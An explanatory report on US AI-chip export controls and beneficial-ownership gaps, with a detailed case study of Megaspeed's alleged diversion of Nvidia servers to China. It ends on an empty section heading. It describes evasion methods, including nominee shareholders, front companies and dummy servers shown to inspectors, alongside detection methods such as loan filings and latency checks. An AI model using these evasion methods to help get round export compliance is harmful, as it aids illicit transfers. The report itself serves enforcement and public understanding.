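# Beneficial ownership, private data centre operators and the enforcement of AI chip export controls

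## Why export controls on AI chips depend on knowing who owns and uses a data centre

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the powerful chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions, which mainly target China. According to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses such chips to speed up military planning and logistics and to improve calculations in the design of weapons, including nuclear weapons.

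Most of these chips end up in data centres, buildings with the power supply and cooling to run large numbers of servers. Customers rent computing power over the internet, so a company in Shenzhen can use a chip in Malaysia. A control based only on where chips are shipped would miss this. BIS therefore requires a licence for chips going to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, wherever the company takes delivery. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Since 19 November 2026 BIS has also restricted chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. Both rules depend on someone being able to find out who owns a data centre's operator and who its customers are. Most operators are private companies, which generally don't publish this information.

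### Licences, exports and transfers

BIS's rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Much of this trade needs no permission. Where it does, the seller must obtain a licence, which BIS defines as its authorisation of an export, a reexport or another regulated activity. The seller does not need to apply for one if the sale meets the conditions of a licence exception, which is a standing permission.

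BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a primer for traders outside the United States, explains that whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use. An AI server's classification depends on the chips inside, and its destination is on the shipping papers. But the seller relies largely on the buyer for information about the end user and end use.

An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport takes the item from one foreign country to another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Shipping a server from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on to Malaysia is a reexport. If the Malaysian buyer later hands it to another company in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. A sale between two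 companies inside the United States is none of these, but the seller is not allowed to go ahead if it knows that the buyer means to export the goods illegally.

Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply "in perpetuity" to graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. An operator that buys chips abroad breaks the rules if it knows that someone exported them without the necessary licence. The EAR can also cover foreign-made products that contain enough US content or derive from US technology. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American firms design.

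Whether a server needs an export licence depends on the destination country and often on the buyer's parent company. Shipments to China need a licence, as it belongs to Country Group D:5, BIS's label for countries under a US arms embargo. In November 2026 BIS extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, in which goods are moved on to a forbidden user or place (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Companies with a US parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the shipment. Of two identical servers shipped to the same building in Malaysia, one could therefore need a licence and the other not, solely because the buyers have different parent companies.

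BIS also restricts particular parties by name through its *Entity List*, which covers foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals to which specified exports need a licence. To list a party, BIS must reasonably believe that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, generally decides. The licence requirement then applies whenever the listed party is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user. A company set up last month will not be on the list. As a partial remedy, BIS can list an address alone when it does not know the name of the party there, or when several listed parties share it. The restrictions then cover every company that uses the address.

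### One server, from the chip designer to the end user

Suppose a designer in California sells eight AI chips to a server maker, which builds them into a single server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore. The designer knows the server maker well and may know which large project the order is for, but it usually has no contract with anyone further down the supply chain. The server maker has the distributor's company papers, a delivery address and perhaps the name of a data centre. Because it ships the server out of the United States, the server maker is the exporter, and Greenberg Traurig notes that the exporter is responsible for seeking a licence or establishing that an exception applies.

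When the distributor sends the server on to an operator in Malaysia, it becomes a reexporter with the same responsibility. It knows the operator's name and can ask who owns the operator. Freight forwarders and banks that help with the delivery count as intermediate consignees. They must guard against diversion but are not responsible for applying for the licence.

The operator is the company that runs the data centre or the servers in it. Once it installs the hardware and rents it out, the relevant facts are in its contracts, invoices and access logs, which no company earlier in the supply chain can see. For a long time, its legal duties were light. It needed a licence for any change in the hardware's end user or end use that the EAR restricted, and it could not take part in a deal that it knew broke the rules. But unless there was a warning sign, the EAR did not generally require it to find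 out who was behind a customer's account. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires data centres to check whether persons in China or another arms-embargoed country own or control their customers, directly or indirectly.

A cloud customer rents the server and may use it to train its own models or resell the capacity by the hour. If it resells, the operator sees one account for dozens of users. The end user knows its own identity and what the chips are computing, but it has no general duty to tell the server maker, whose name it may never learn. However, nobody may misrepresent or conceal material facts in export documents.

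The company that must decide about the licence is therefore far removed from many of the facts it needs. Yet *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's standing guidance for exporters, lists advanced computing items among the goods whose ultimate owner and user a seller would typically know. If an order leaves either uncertain, that is a warning sign the seller must resolve before shipping.

BIS can learn more about who will use the chips when a sale needs a licence, because it can make answers a condition of approval. A January 2026 rule on licences for chips going to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants to list remote end users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS receives no such list for sales that need no licence. The rule also requires the recipient to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised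 parties from gaining remote access.

### Who owns the operator, who owns the chips, who uses them

The Malaysian company register lists Birch Holdings, of Singapore, as the holder of all shares in the Malaysian operator, here called Alder Compute (all names are invented). Birch is therefore Alder's *legal owner*, the party recorded as holding the shares. Cedar Group, a British Virgin Islands company with its headquarters in Shenzhen, holds all the shares in Birch. Cedar is the *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the chain. Cedar's only registered shareholder is a clerk in a law office. She put up no money and votes as a client tells her to, which makes her a *nominee*, a person who holds shares or a directorship on behalf of another. Her client, a businessman who paid for the shares and takes the profits, is the *beneficial owner*, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls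 the company.

An exporter selling to Alder needs to know about Cedar, because Cedar's headquarters in Shenzhen means that sales to Alder, a Malaysian company, require a licence. The exporter can trace ownership to Singapore through the Malaysian register, and from there to the British Virgin Islands through the Singapore register. It must then learn where Cedar is actually managed, which a certificate of incorporation does not show. A nominee can also hide a Chinese parent. If Cedar were headquartered in London and the clerk held its shares for a Shenzhen company instead of the businessman, the chain would look harmless, but the ultimate parent would be Chinese and no shareholder record would show it. The businessman's nationality does not by itself decide whether a licence is needed, because the test concerns where companies are headquartered.

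Alder may not own any of the chips in its data centre. A leasing firm in Tokyo might own the servers and lease them to Alder, or a tenant might bring its own servers and pay Alder only for space, power and cooling. The user could be another company, such as a software firm in Jakarta that rents the servers and trains a model for a client in Beijing. Greenberg Traurig advises operators that only host other people's machines not to assume that export controls don't concern them, and to find out who owns and uses the GPUs in their buildings.

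A man in Shenzhen owns the operator, Alder, through two companies and a nominee; a lessor in Tokyo owns the chips; and a firm in Jakarta uses them on behalf of a client firm in Beijing. Alder's ownership determines whether it may receive chips without a licence. Knowing who owns the chips helps to show who would be responsible for a later sale of them. Who uses the chips matters for the controls on end use and remote access, and even a complete record of Alder's shareholders would not identify the client in Beijing.

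### Why so little of this is public

Corporate disclosure laws developed mainly to protect investors in traded securities. People who buy shares on a stock exchange cannot inspect the company's books, so the law requires the company to publish accounts, identify large shareholders and warn of risks such as heavy dependence on one customer. A private company has few shareholders, who can question the managers directly or negotiate a contractual right to information, so legislators have seen less reason to make it inform the public. Most countries keep company registers, but these typically record legal rather than beneficial owners. Where registers of beneficial owners exist, the public often cannot consult them.

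Customer names are even better protected. Companies treat their customer lists as trade secrets, which have value because rivals do not have them and which the law generally protects as long as the company takes reasonable care to keep them confidential. Cloud contracts commonly add a promise of secrecy, which customers want because competitors could infer something about what they are building from the size of the cluster they rent. An operator whose clients have done nothing wrong will usually publish no more about them than Alder does, so an exporter can infer little from an operator's silence and has to ask who the customers are.

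### Knowledge and red flags

The EAR's controls on end use generally bind a seller only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user, so how hard a seller has to ask depends on how that word is defined. BIS defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Conscious disregard of known facts and wilful avoidance of facts are both evidence of such awareness, so a seller can have "knowledge" of something it deliberately avoided finding out.

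The high-probability wording has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, summarises it as the question "What did you really think was happening?" The same wording has been in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing foreign officials, since 1988, and there it applies to companies that pay bribes through an agent. It has a long history of enforcement under that law, but in export control the standard is "relatively untested", according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), so it is hard to say how many ignored signs add up to a high probability.

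BIS explains how exporters should act under this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. The seller first looks for red flags, which are circumstances that suggest an improper end use, end user or destination, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers or a customer with little or no business background. If the seller finds no red flag in the information it receives, it may rely on what the customer has said and has no duty to "go behind" it, unless a provision of the EAR requires more. If it finds one, it must inquire and then reassess all the information. The sale can proceed if there is a good explanation. A seller that ships without one risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense, and a seller still in doubt should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS.

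BIS also bars companies from "self-blinding", for example by telling sales staff to steer customers away from the subject of end use. Such a policy gives no protection and would usually count against the company in an enforcement case. A single employee's knowledge can count as the firm's.

The seller's duty to inquire is weak because it begins only when there is a warning sign, and a carefully prepared front company shows few. If the company has a plausible website, a real office and a signed statement about its business, the seller may find no warning signs to resolve, in which case it can rely on the customer's word.

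### The May 2025 guidance on chip diversion

BIS guidance issued on 13 May 2025 lists eleven new red flags for sellers of advanced chips and treats missing information as a warning sign in itself. Some of the red flags concern the buyer's history and premises: a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, a company with almost no online presence, a large order for a residential address, or an end user whose address is a virtual office. The red flags apply to domestic as well as foreign customers, so a sale within California can raise them.

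Other red flags concern ownership, buildings and users. A seller has a red flag if it cannot determine whether the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country, or if the customer refuses to disclose this. Another arises if the data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run the servers, since they will probably be moved elsewhere if the site cannot run them. A third arises if a customer that provides infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing power, does not or cannot affirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China. A seller dealing with Alder could no longer stop checking ownership at Birch Holdings, because it must inquire further if it cannot trace the chain to the top.

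Alongside the red flags, BIS recommended that sellers check a new customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure, and ask whether its line of business fits the order. It also recommended that they obtain a certificate identifying every party to the transaction, and a written attestation from the data centre that the end user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS describes site visits, or the use of independent auditors instead, as best practice. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough to power several thousand top-end chips, merit additional scrutiny because they could supply computing power for large-scale training.

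Much of this is advice, and BIS told companies with their own certificates that it did not mean to replace them. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the customer. An auditor can count servers and inspect the power supply, but must rely on the operator's word that no Chinese company uses them, and the operator must rely on the word of its customers. Morgan Lewis expects that US authorities will not accept certificates as sufficient where the circumstances point to diversion, but that does not cover cases in which nothing looks wrong.

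### The legal effect of not knowing

Under the end-use controls that BIS described in May 2025, whether a sale needed a licence could depend on what the seller knew. A company might need a licence to supply chips to an IaaS provider if it knew that the provider would train AI models for companies headquartered in China and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A seller that had inquired honestly and learned neither committed no end-use violation, even if a military laboratory trained its model on those chips. The November 2026 rule removed the need to show a military purpose where the computing power is large enough. It kept knowledge as a condition, and Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must have that knowledge at the time of the transaction.

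Other parts of the EAR are stricter. Most US export controls impose strict liability, according to Greenberg Traurig, so a seller that ships without a required licence has broken the rules whatever it believed, and its state of mind mainly affects the penalty. A concealed Chinese parent can therefore put an honest exporter in breach. But BIS also has to discover the parent, and the same nominees and offshore companies make that harder. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a $50 million order of servers exposes the seller to a penalty of up to $100 million. Criminal cases are rare but can bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Legislation pending in June 2026 would raise the civil multiple to four times the transaction's value, according to Morgan Lewis.

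BIS can also put foreign parties on the Entity List when they have not broken a rule. Its May 2025 guidance warned that it may do this to parties that train models on behalf of Chinese companies if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) treats this as a threat to punish parties that lacked the knowledge a formal violation requires. To list a party, BIS needs only a reasonable belief about the party's conduct or the risk it poses, but it must also have a name or an address.

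## Megaspeed: a private operator whose owners were disputed

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, to the Entity List, although no authority had found that it broke US export rules. BIS also listed Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand and two other companies in Singapore. One was Swiftdata, to which Megaspeed's former chief executive had transferred her ownership, and the other was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), BIS saw a "significant risk" that these companies were diverting, or would divert, advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

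US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and Singapore's police since February 2025. Published accounts still differed on who controlled the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

### From gaming company to Nvidia partner

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of the Chinese gaming business 7Road. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes 7Road as having ties to the Chinese state, but US senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it government-owned in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate. The Singapore company split from 7Road in 2023 and took the name Megaspeed International that March. By November it was an official Nvidia cloud partner for the Asia-Pacific region, according to a letter from Nvidia that Megaspeed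 posted on its website.

BIS's licence requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent dates from the same month. Also in late 2023, Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who controlled Megaspeed, transferred her ownership to Swiftdata. The timing does not prove why she did so, but a seller that knew of the transfer would have had reason to ask about it.

Megaspeed grew quickly. Its 2024 accounts list seven foreign subsidiaries, three in Malaysia and one each in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). One of the Malaysian companies, Speedmatrix, had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, roughly $2 billion, at the end of 2024.

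Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers. Megaspeed's suppliers included Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Chips that went to Megaspeed could therefore appear in Nvidia's books as a sale to another company.

### How much Megaspeed bought

Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, largely because they count different things over different periods.

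| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | One year, 2024 | Nvidia chips, worked out from the share of sales in Cotton's letter |
| More than $4.8 billion | Two years | Nvidia chips |
| $4.2 billion | Not stated | Advance payments by Apex to Megaspeed and other companies |
| $13.3 billion | 2024 and 2025 | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions |

Cotton's letter, which summarises an October 2025 investigation by The New York Times, says Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2 percent of a US chip company's worldwide data centre sales in the previous year. Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $115 billion in its financial year to January 2025, so 2 percent is a little over $2 billion.

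Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives the $4.8 billion figure and dates the purchases to "the past two years". The article came out in November 2026, but Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Either the two years ended earlier than the article implies, or other companies went on supplying Megaspeed. Some press reports give totals of more than $7 billion, which could cover a longer period or include orders and deposits as well as delivered chips.

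Reuters journalists obtained the largest figure, $13.3 billion, from Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals, which they describe in AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The figure includes loans and customer deposits, so it is not a purchase total. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) notes that about $300 million of it is agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. If a customer's deposit paid for an order of servers, the same money could be counted twice.

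The records contain some evidence of who was paying. One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another shows a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced widely available type. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, which suggests full racks holding dozens of chips each. If the order reflects the price of the hardware, Apex's deposit was enough to pay for all 615 systems. A person familiar with the arrangement told Reuters that such prepayments are common between data centre firms and their customers.

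Apex was contracting for computing power in overseas data centres, not buying the machines. Chinese companies could often make such contracts lawfully before November 2026. The records do not identify the end users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

### Two governments investigate

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (16 November 2026) gives this chronology.

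Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were looking for offences under Singapore law, mainly false declarations connected with server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations.

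On 24 June 2025, BIS agents carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed, a visit to check that exported goods are at their declared location. Huang was present. According to the ministry, Singapore first learned from this visit that the United States was interested in Megaspeed, four months into Singapore's own investigation. The ministry calls the visit voluntary, while the US departments call it an "enforcement action" that BIS carried out together with Singaporean officers. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

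Singapore's investigators could not settle the central question from records in Singapore. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). The police wanted information from Super Micro, a US server maker whose machines were relevant to the case, but the ministry says the company gave limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with US officials on 7 July 2025 and repeated its request several times from September. It says it had still received little help by November 2026. Super Micro has said it works closely with the authorities against illicit diversion.

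In February 2026 the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence relating to the possible false declarations. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to downplay her role in Megaspeed. They issued a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The ministry says the police did not investigate her for espionage and are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

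Singapore has brought charges in other server cases. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) names three companies in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life, but not Megaspeed.

### What reporters found in 2025

The public first learned much of this from the press. According to Cotton's summary, The New York Times found near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees said they rarely saw Megaspeed's executives. The newspaper also described a Malaysian data centre where US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. Cherney of Reuters adds that the investigation described chips in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely.

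A chip might be sitting in a box in Malaysia for several reasons, including that the building is waiting for power or cooling, or that the owner intends to ship the chip to China. Using chips remotely from China was a separate matter, and was often lawful under the 2025 rules. Much of the reporting on Megaspeed covers both shipments and remote use, but only physically moving chips to China would clearly have broken the rules at the time.

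A Bloomberg investigation published in December 2025 compared the hardware Megaspeed had imported with the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed had imported more than those sites seemed able to account for. The comparison relies on power use. A server with eight high-end chips needs roughly 10 kilowatts before cooling, so 1,000 of them need about 10 megawatts. If an operator has imported 1,000 such servers and its known sites can supply only 4 megawatts, about 600 of the servers are either switched off or somewhere else.

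The same reasoning applies to counting machines during a visit. If inspectors see fewer chips than the operator imported, the rest may be in storage, at a site they did not visit, with another lawful owner, or in China. Investigators can use the shortfall to work out how many machines to look for, but they need serial numbers and records of each transfer to find out where the machines went.

Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. This is compatible with Bloomberg's figures if the missing machines were at sites Nvidia had not visited, but Nvidia could not have known they were there without seeing them.

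### Who controlled Megaspeed

According to company records, Huang controlled Megaspeed until late 2023, when she transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, a Singapore-registered company that became Megaspeed's legal owner. AsiaOne does not name Swiftdata's shareholders or say whether anyone paid for the transfer.

Nvidia said its checks had found that Megaspeed had an owner outside China and no Chinese shareholders. This is consistent with the company records, but those records are limited. A check that stopped at Swiftdata, a Singapore company, would have found no shareholder in mainland China. It would have revealed much less about Swiftdata's beneficial owner and would not have detected a nominee.

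Reporters found signs that people in China managed the company. According to Cotton's letter, most of Megaspeed's executives were based there, including James Tan, a Singaporean who lived in Shanghai and was chief executive by October 2025. Accounts of Huang's stake also differ. A year after that letter, CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) still called her the "controlling shareholder", which is hard to reconcile with a complete transfer in 2023. Both could be right if she kept a controlling interest through Swiftdata, but neither account establishes that she did.

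Singapore's Home Affairs ministry described Huang as Megaspeed's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers". This implies that there were other key controllers, whom the ministry did not name. The description also doesn't specify whether her control came from shares, her posts or a private arrangement. Singapore companies must keep a register of their controllers, but the public cannot consult it. The police found that Huang had downplayed her role. If she misdescribed it to investigators who held her passport, she was unlikely to describe it more accurately in a chip supplier's questionnaire. Megaspeed says that she left the company in August 2025.

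All of these accounts could be true and the licensing question would still be open, because the test is where Megaspeed and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, whatever the nationality of the shareholders. If Swiftdata had an independent owner and managers in Singapore, Megaspeed would have passed. If a Chinese company held Swiftdata through a nominee, Megaspeed would have failed, even though every name on the register was foreign. It might also have failed with no Chinese shareholders if its managers actually ran the business from Shanghai. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing, so a parent company headquartered there would also have counted as Chinese.

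Nvidia's statement about shareholders therefore addressed only part of the legal test. To apply the rest, a seller would have needed to know who made decisions at Megaspeed and where they worked, which is harder to establish from documents.

### Loan records in Malaysia

Another type of public record revealed a connection that the list of shareholders did not. When a company borrows money or takes a large advance payment, it may offer its property as security, which the other party can claim if the company fails to repay the money or meet its obligations. In many countries the parties register this claim, known as a charge, so that later lenders know the property is already pledged.

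Cheong and Liang obtained Malaysian corporate records showing that Speedmatrix had pledged IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex under an agreement dated 18 June 2024. This charge was still active on 11 November 2026. Apex dates from July 2023 and is registered at a Singapore building that Alibaba and its online shopping unit, Lazada, lease. Anyone who looked up the charge in the second half of 2024 could have learned that an Alibaba company had a claim on the equipment of one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region.

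The short-seller Culper Research drew attention to the connection in May 2026, alleging that Alibaba might have financed Megaspeed's purchases by passing billions of dollars through Apex. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, so its interpretation calls for some caution, but Apex's charge is on the public record. The charge shows that Speedmatrix has a large commercial relationship with a Chinese group, which gives a seller good reason to ask for the contract. It does not make Apex an owner of Speedmatrix, or show where the chips were or who used them.

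### How reporters traced servers to China

Journalists later used the same type of record inside China. Bloomberg reported on 27 November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang (*Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026, in The Business Times). One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from a local bank. The collateral was a machine whose serial number identified it as a GB300 NVL72, a rack about 2 metres tall that holds 72 of Nvidia's most powerful chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said that these systems were too big to smuggle. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, which has a parent company in Tokyo, described a server with Blackwell chips in documents for a 90 million yuan loan.

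The New York Times extended the search a few days later. Its findings, published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), cover nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Twenty-eight of the servers had Blackwell chips, which the United States has never authorised for sale to China. Most of the others had H100 or H200 chips from the previous generation. The United States still bars sales of the H100 to China but has allowed sales of the H200 since December 2025, although many of the filings are older than that.

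The reporters worked through hundreds of pages of filings at China's central bank, in which companies list the servers they have pledged for loans. The filings describe the machines in general terms, such as "AI high-performance servers", and never mention Nvidia, but they include serial numbers. The reporters compared these numbers with records on the websites of the two manufacturers, Super Micro and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, to identify each server's model and the chips inside.

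Loan filings are more credible than the statements buyers sign to obtain chips, because neither the borrower nor the bank writes them for export control officials. A borrower that smuggled servers would want to hide them from a US inspector, but it cannot hide them from a bank that is lending against them. The bank wants an exact description, since a wrong serial number could weaken its claim to the machine.

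The method finds only equipment that someone has pledged, so it misses equipment bought with cash. A borrower could also invent a serial number or copy one from another machine to obtain a loan. The filing shows that a company in China claimed to have the server on a certain date, which is strong evidence that the server was there but little evidence of how it arrived.

The filings do not by themselves show that the servers came from Megaspeed. The reporters found a connection through the companies that received the servers. Two of these, Wuhu Century Longteng and Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng, received the servers with H100 and H200 chips, and a person who appears to be a member of Huang's family chaired Wuhu Century Longteng until 2024. The servers could have reached the companies through a distributor unconnected to Megaspeed. Super Micro said it did not do business with the companies, and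 Gigabyte said it was looking into the matter. The newspaper could not reach Huang for comment.

Investigators may be able to trace the missing part of the route. Server makers generally know which customer first bought a machine with a given serial number, and Commerce has asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. A serial number that appears in both a Chinese loan filing and an invoice to Megaspeed would show that the server passed through Megaspeed, but no one has published such a match.

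### The US criminal case

The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation of Megaspeed after the June 2025 site visit. Press reports give different reasons for the handover. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (2026), by the Taiwanese journalist 吳, says that other outlets, including The New York Times and Bloomberg, reported that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. In their joint statement, the two departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting and presented the handover as the next step after the visit. They did not say which reports were wrong.

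They were responding to a sudden rise in public interest. Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026 after reports about his connection with Alice Huang, and he returned 11 days later. Some of the reports alleged that she had worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. On the day he resigned, Megaspeed said it took its export control obligations "extremely seriously", had cooperated with US authorities and had hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips.

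Prosecutors brought the first charges that refer to Megaspeed on 8 December 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces a case against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. Prosecutors had already charged Liaw and Chang, both former Super Micro officials, in March 2026. They now allege that the three men conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) lists the charges against each man as conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States. No court has yet tested these allegations, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

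ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) identifies Shao as the head of a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors connect with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. He was not an executive of Megaspeed. The article values the servers in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion, including those for customers other than Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China.

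If this is true, a supplier could have thoroughly investigated who owned its buyers, Shao's companies, and still not have come across Megaspeed's name. The supplier needed to know whom those companies were buying for, which shareholder registers don't record.

Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators kept "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work, and showed them to inspectors after the real machines had left for China. An inspector who only counted the boxes in a rack would miss this, but one who switched the servers on and read the serial numbers from the chips would be much more likely to notice.

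The Justice Department's view of Megaspeed has hardened. In November it referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". By December it was saying that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion of export-controlled technology to China", according to *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* (Shalev, 2026).

### Nvidia's new checks

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would hire a chief compliance officer and require overseas buyers to use software that tracks the location of its chips. The next day Jensen Huang told members of Congress that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. His wording is close to the EAR's knowledge standard, but that standard also covers wilful avoidance of the facts.

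A compliance officer can choose what to ask and refuse a sale when the answers are poor, but must rely on documents from buyers. Location software provides information that does not come from the buyer. For example, it can measure how long a server takes to answer a signal from a computer at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server answers a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the server is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. A slow answer is less informative because a congested network can delay a signal over any distance.

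Such software would detect some of the alleged problems here. A dummy server cannot respond, and a working server in Shanghai could not appear to be in Malaysia. But a server that is switched off or disconnected from the internet would not respond either, nor would the boxed chips that officials found in Malaysia. The seller therefore has to treat a missing response as a warning sign and send someone to inspect the site. Cotton had earlier introduced a bill to require location checks on chips after their sale.

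The software also shows only where a chip is, not who rents it, so it cannot provide the customer information that BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on.

### What a seller could have learned, and from what

If a server maker with an order from Megaspeed in early 2024 could have consulted a complete and truthful record of Megaspeed's ownership, it would have learned who ultimately owned Swiftdata, whether Huang had kept an interest and who the other "key controllers" were. If the ultimate owner was a company headquartered in China, the server maker would have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the sale before any chips shipped. If the owner was Huang alone, that fact would not in itself have required a licence, but the seller would still have had good reason to ask why she had moved her shares into another company and where her managers worked.

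The record would not have helped explain the boxed chips in Malaysia or the gap between imports and known capacity. Someone had to go to the sites, compare serial numbers with invoices and return later to see whether the machines were still there. A visit would also have tested the claim that Megaspeed was a Singapore business, since an office where staff rarely see the executives is unlikely to be a headquarters.

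The seller could not have learned from the ownership record or the visit that Apex was reserving computing power on a large scale. It would have needed Megaspeed's customer list or, from June 2024, the Malaysian charge. Even with the list, the seller might lawfully have gone ahead with the sale, because renting chips abroad to a Chinese group was often legal at the time. If Apex passed the capacity on to others, only Apex's records would have identified the end users.

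## Aivres and RiCloud AI: Chinese-owned buyers incorporated in California

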